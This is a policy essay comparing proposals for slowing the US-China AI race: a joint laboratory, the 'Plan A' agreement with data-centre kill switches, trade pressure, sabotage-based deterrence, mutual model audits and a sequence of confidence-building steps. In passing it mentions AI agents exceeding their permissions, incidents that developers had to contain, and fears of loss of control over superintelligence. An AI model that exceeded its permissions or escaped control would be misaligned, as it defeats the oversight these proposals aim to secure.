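According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced in a second essay on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei also asked for a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and letting a regulator block dangerous models. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence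 could exceed human abilities.

Anthropic's six-week delay fits Amodei's rule because it is well within a lead of about six months, and a longer delay could fit too. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that America's 16-to-1 advantage in compute should give it a 13-month lead, about half of which Chinese laboratories recover through distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, the 13 months would fall to about 10. The actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 5 if distillation still closed half the gap, or to about 3 if it still closed 6.5 months of it.

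This rough calculation suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without China's permission, but couldn't keep that up for several years. For a longer slowdown, it would need something from China.

### Sharing the lead

One way to settle the dispute over who keeps the lead is for neither country to have it. In their April 2025 essay *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because AI is too useful. Giving up advanced AI also means giving up new medicines and economic growth, whereas a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. They note that software can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader could end the race at any time by sharing its best model. However, it might share an inferior model and secretly keep a better one.

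They propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that both governments would fund until it was the best in the world. Each country would then know it had the most capable model available. The laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

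The United States would give up its lead and much of its advantage in chips in return for protection against a Chinese breakthrough. China would gain parity but give up its best researchers' independence. Nobody would punish a country that cheated, and the agreement would hold only while the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every secret project. The laboratory's staff could also take what they learned back to a secret project.

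The equal split is probably the hardest part to sell. Colin Kahl estimates that 70 per cent of all compute is in American hands and 10 per cent in Chinese hands. If the compute for running models is divided the same way, an equal split would require American companies to hand over about 43 per cent of theirs. No American president could easily defend that, and the companies' shareholders would probably sue.

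Triolo and Graylin have proposed a less demanding option, a CERN for AI. CERN's members contribute according to national income, and the laboratory does no military work and publishes its results. A similar AI laboratory could do useful research without merging companies or dividing chips, but it would leave both countries free to keep racing.

AI 2040's "Plan A", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, would remove the lead by a different route. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to take over AI research completely by about the end of 2028. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarise the four principles of the agreement he wants instead:

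- Both countries would ban rapid self-improvement, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040.
- Developers would publish almost everything about how they train frontier models, while customers' conversations would stay private.
- Companies in several countries would be free to catch up with the leaders.
- If the agreement failed, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built under it, because otherwise a new race would start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

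Each country would give its rival a way to destroy its new data centres, either by handing over a kill switch or by building them where the rival could easily reach them. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. Each government would regulate its own companies, so neither would answer to a world regulator.

The United States would gain time to make AI safe and a view into Chinese research, but would lose its lead and its technical secrets. China would gain a place near the frontier but would have to open its training sites. Under the plan, the economy would still double every year or so, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

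Friedman thinks the plan requires each state to do what it does worst. Beijing can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but has little experience of independent audits or outside limits on the Communist Party. American institutions are better at auditing, but a president could not reorganise an industry unless Congress, the courts and private owners cooperated. Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain would also want something in return for taking part.

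He is just as critical of the exposed data centres. Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because some missiles would survive a first strike. A data centre built to be easy to destroy has no such protection, so a false alarm could tempt its owner to use it quickly or a rival to destroy it first.

The people who wrote Plan A don't expect it to happen. They put the chance of it or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox, while Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. He adds that they see a 48 per cent chance that the agreement, once reached, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Even at 20 per cent, the chance that the two countries would reach the agreement and keep it working for a decade is only about one in ten. Kokotajlo defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. He now wants the United States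 to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, for example by reserving 80 per cent of their computing for customers and 20 per cent for research.

### Making refusal costly

By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib were less confident in generosity. Writing together again, they argued that the United States must be ready to threaten "trade throttling" to get a mutual pacing deal, under which both countries would slow down. China would escape new trade limits, and the United States would not have to slow down alone. The threat would still have to come with terms Beijing could accept.

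A threat works only if the threatened country expects to do better by complying. Suppose China would lose 4 units from pacing and 10 from throttled trade. If it refuses to pace, it sees a 70 per cent chance of throttling, so its expected loss is 7. If it agrees but still sees a 10 per cent chance of throttling, its expected loss is 4 plus 1, or 5, so it should agree. If it puts that chance at 40 per cent, its expected loss from agreeing is 8, and it should refuse. Washington therefore has to make its promise not to throttle trade with a compliant China as believable as its threat.

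Recent events weaken both. Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war made Trump back down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that Trump's 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage. The Carnegie Endowment found that he had agreed to sell China better chips, apparently for nothing in return, weeks after winning a trade truce without offering them.

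In November Washington tightened the rules again, also without asking for pacing, by targeting the overseas data centres that Chinese laboratories rent. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Hong Kong's main technology index fell 13 per cent in two weeks, so such pressure clearly hurts. But after the summit Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the restrictions will stay whatever they do.

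Trade pressure may not be able to achieve some goals. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, applies political scientist William Norris's argument that economic pressure works when the target depends on the trade more than the sender does, can't buy the same goods elsewhere, and can tolerate making the concession. China controls about 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals that many electronics and weapons need, so the United States is vulnerable too. And if Beijing regards advanced AI as essential to its survival, no level of tariffs will make it accept a permanent limit, so a six-month pause is a more realistic demand.

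Chip sales could give Washington more precise leverage. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one. Negotiators could adjust that advantage in return for restraint. But each safety meeting could then become an argument about chip concessions, which is why Gewirtz and Sheehan advised against mixing chips with safety.

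Deterrence by sabotage does not need a signed agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Wang then ran Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, so no state should expect the attempt to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by spying, then secretly tamper with a training run, attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre.

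Each country gives up the hope of dominance and gets some assurance that its rival can't achieve it either. To keep the deal stable, the three authors want governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell ordinary AI work from a dangerous project.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can retaliate after its enemy attacks, whereas a country relying on sabotage has to notice a dangerous project and stop it in time. Developers save copies of a model during training, so tampering may set them back only days or weeks. Inspectors can't rule out well-hidden data centres with 10,000 chips or more, so a country may not find every site it needs to sabotage.

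*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat of attack as a source of stability, but Goldstein and Salib consider it one of the main reasons to end the race. They fear that a country falling behind would attack the leader to avoid permanent defeat, and they note that experts disagree sharply about whether it could do so without starting a full-scale war. The threat also gives no protection against an accident in a project that nobody thought worth attacking. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, dwelt on loss of control in a November 2026 essay, writing that he found it hard to imagine humans controlling AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

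### Stepping back from restrictions

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University would begin with the models each country already keeps from the other. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, July 2026) describes how Washington now uses export controls to decide who may use American models. The June order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline came three days after its release, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and limiting who can use them. It has also told users to remove Anthropic's models, and American officials are considering wider bans on Chinese ones.

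These bans would be expensive. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. He proposes that a neutral body set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that approved auditors test every model before release, wherever it was made. Each government would give up the freedom to ban models for vague security reasons. In return, its companies would get access to the other country's models, and its people would be better protected against dangerous ones.

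The United States could enforce the standards on open-weight models by forbidding cloud companies and websites such as Hugging Face from hosting uncertified ones, but people could still download them from sites elsewhere. A deeper problem is who sets the limits. MacCarthy suggests that China might copy the American system or rely on it, but Beijing is unlikely to do so unless it helps write the standards. Washington has also moved away from such cooperation since he wrote. In mid-October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology, Global Times reports. His plan would also mainly delay releases, so laboratories could keep training larger models during the audits.

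All these proposals rely on assumptions about how the two governments will behave.

| Proposal | US gives up | China gives up | Enforcement | Assumption about Washington | Assumption about Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | Its lead and an equal share of compute for running models | Independence of its best laboratory | The joint laboratory stays ahead of all others | It values parity more than a chance to win | It won't run a better project in secret |
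| Plan A | Its lead and technical secrets | Secrecy at training sites | Inspections, kill switches and exposed data centres | It can control its companies for a decade | It will accept deep outside inspection |
| Trade pressure | Some speed, and the option to throttle a China that complies | Some speed | Threat of trade limits | It will carry out its threats and keep its promises | It fears lost trade more than a temporary slowdown |
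| Mutual step back | Broad bans on Chinese models | Broad bans on American models | Audits and rules for hosting sites | It wants safe competition, not protection for its companies | It will accept shared standards |
| Threatened sabotage | A bid for dominance | A bid for dominance | Spying, cyberattacks and ultimately force | It will tolerate limited sabotage without starting a war | It can detect an American bid in time, and will also show restraint |

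The assumptions about Washington are no safer than those about Beijing. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* doubts that China would make or keep strong safety commitments, and that is a serious risk for every agreement in the table. But Plan A and the trade proposal would also fail if the next American president abandoned them.

### A sequence of small steps

Friedman would start with narrow promises, to which he adds concessions that each side can reverse and an agreed notice period for leaving the deal. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that major arms control agreements have usually relied on ceilings, timetables and gradual reductions instead of an immediate halt.

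Small steps help build confidence only if a government that planned to cheat would be reluctant to take them, so the easiest steps reveal the least about the other side. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is sincere, and that a sincere government would always take a given step. If an insincere government would take it 80 per cent of the time, seeing Beijing take it raises Washington's confidence only to about 56 per cent. If an insincere government would take it 20 per cent of the time, confidence rises to about 83 per cent.

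A sequence might look like this, with each government moving only after the other has completed the previous step.

1. Each government names an office to run the incident channel and exchanges test messages. This costs almost nothing, so it is unlikely to fail, but it also says little about anyone's intentions.
2. Each reports a real incident, including what the AI did and how the developer contained it. Schaefer's podcast discussion suggests that China's handling of COVID-19 is a warning here, because Beijing might close the door after a major incident. An American company facing lawsuits could be just as reluctant to talk.
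3. Testers in both countries run the same test of whether AI agents exceed their permissions, then exchange results. Bessent expects the two countries to compare testing methods, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports, and the October Global Times commentary also suggested work on agent tests. But a company that shares a bad result may find it quoted in the next proposal to ban its models.
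4. Both governments require 60 days of testing before developers release a frontier model. China already reviews models before release, mostly for their content, and could extend that system. Washington would need a new law or a broader use of export controls, and Trump's opposition could stop either.
5. Each declares its largest civilian data centres and lets foreign inspectors into one. The first real test of secrecy comes here, and military or intelligence agencies in either country could object.
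6. For six months, neither country starts a training run above an agreed size, and Washington eases some chip restrictions in return.

The sixth step is the first that would slow development, and it again requires a choice between a freeze, which favours the United States, and a common ceiling, which favours China. Easing export controls on chips could help the two governments agree, but the US president may not be able to promise that. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

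Chip sales would also be a hard concession to reverse. If China resumed training after three months, Washington could stop selling chips, but it couldn't recover the ones already delivered. Rented access to chips in a third country would be much easier to cut off, but Washington has already restricted it.
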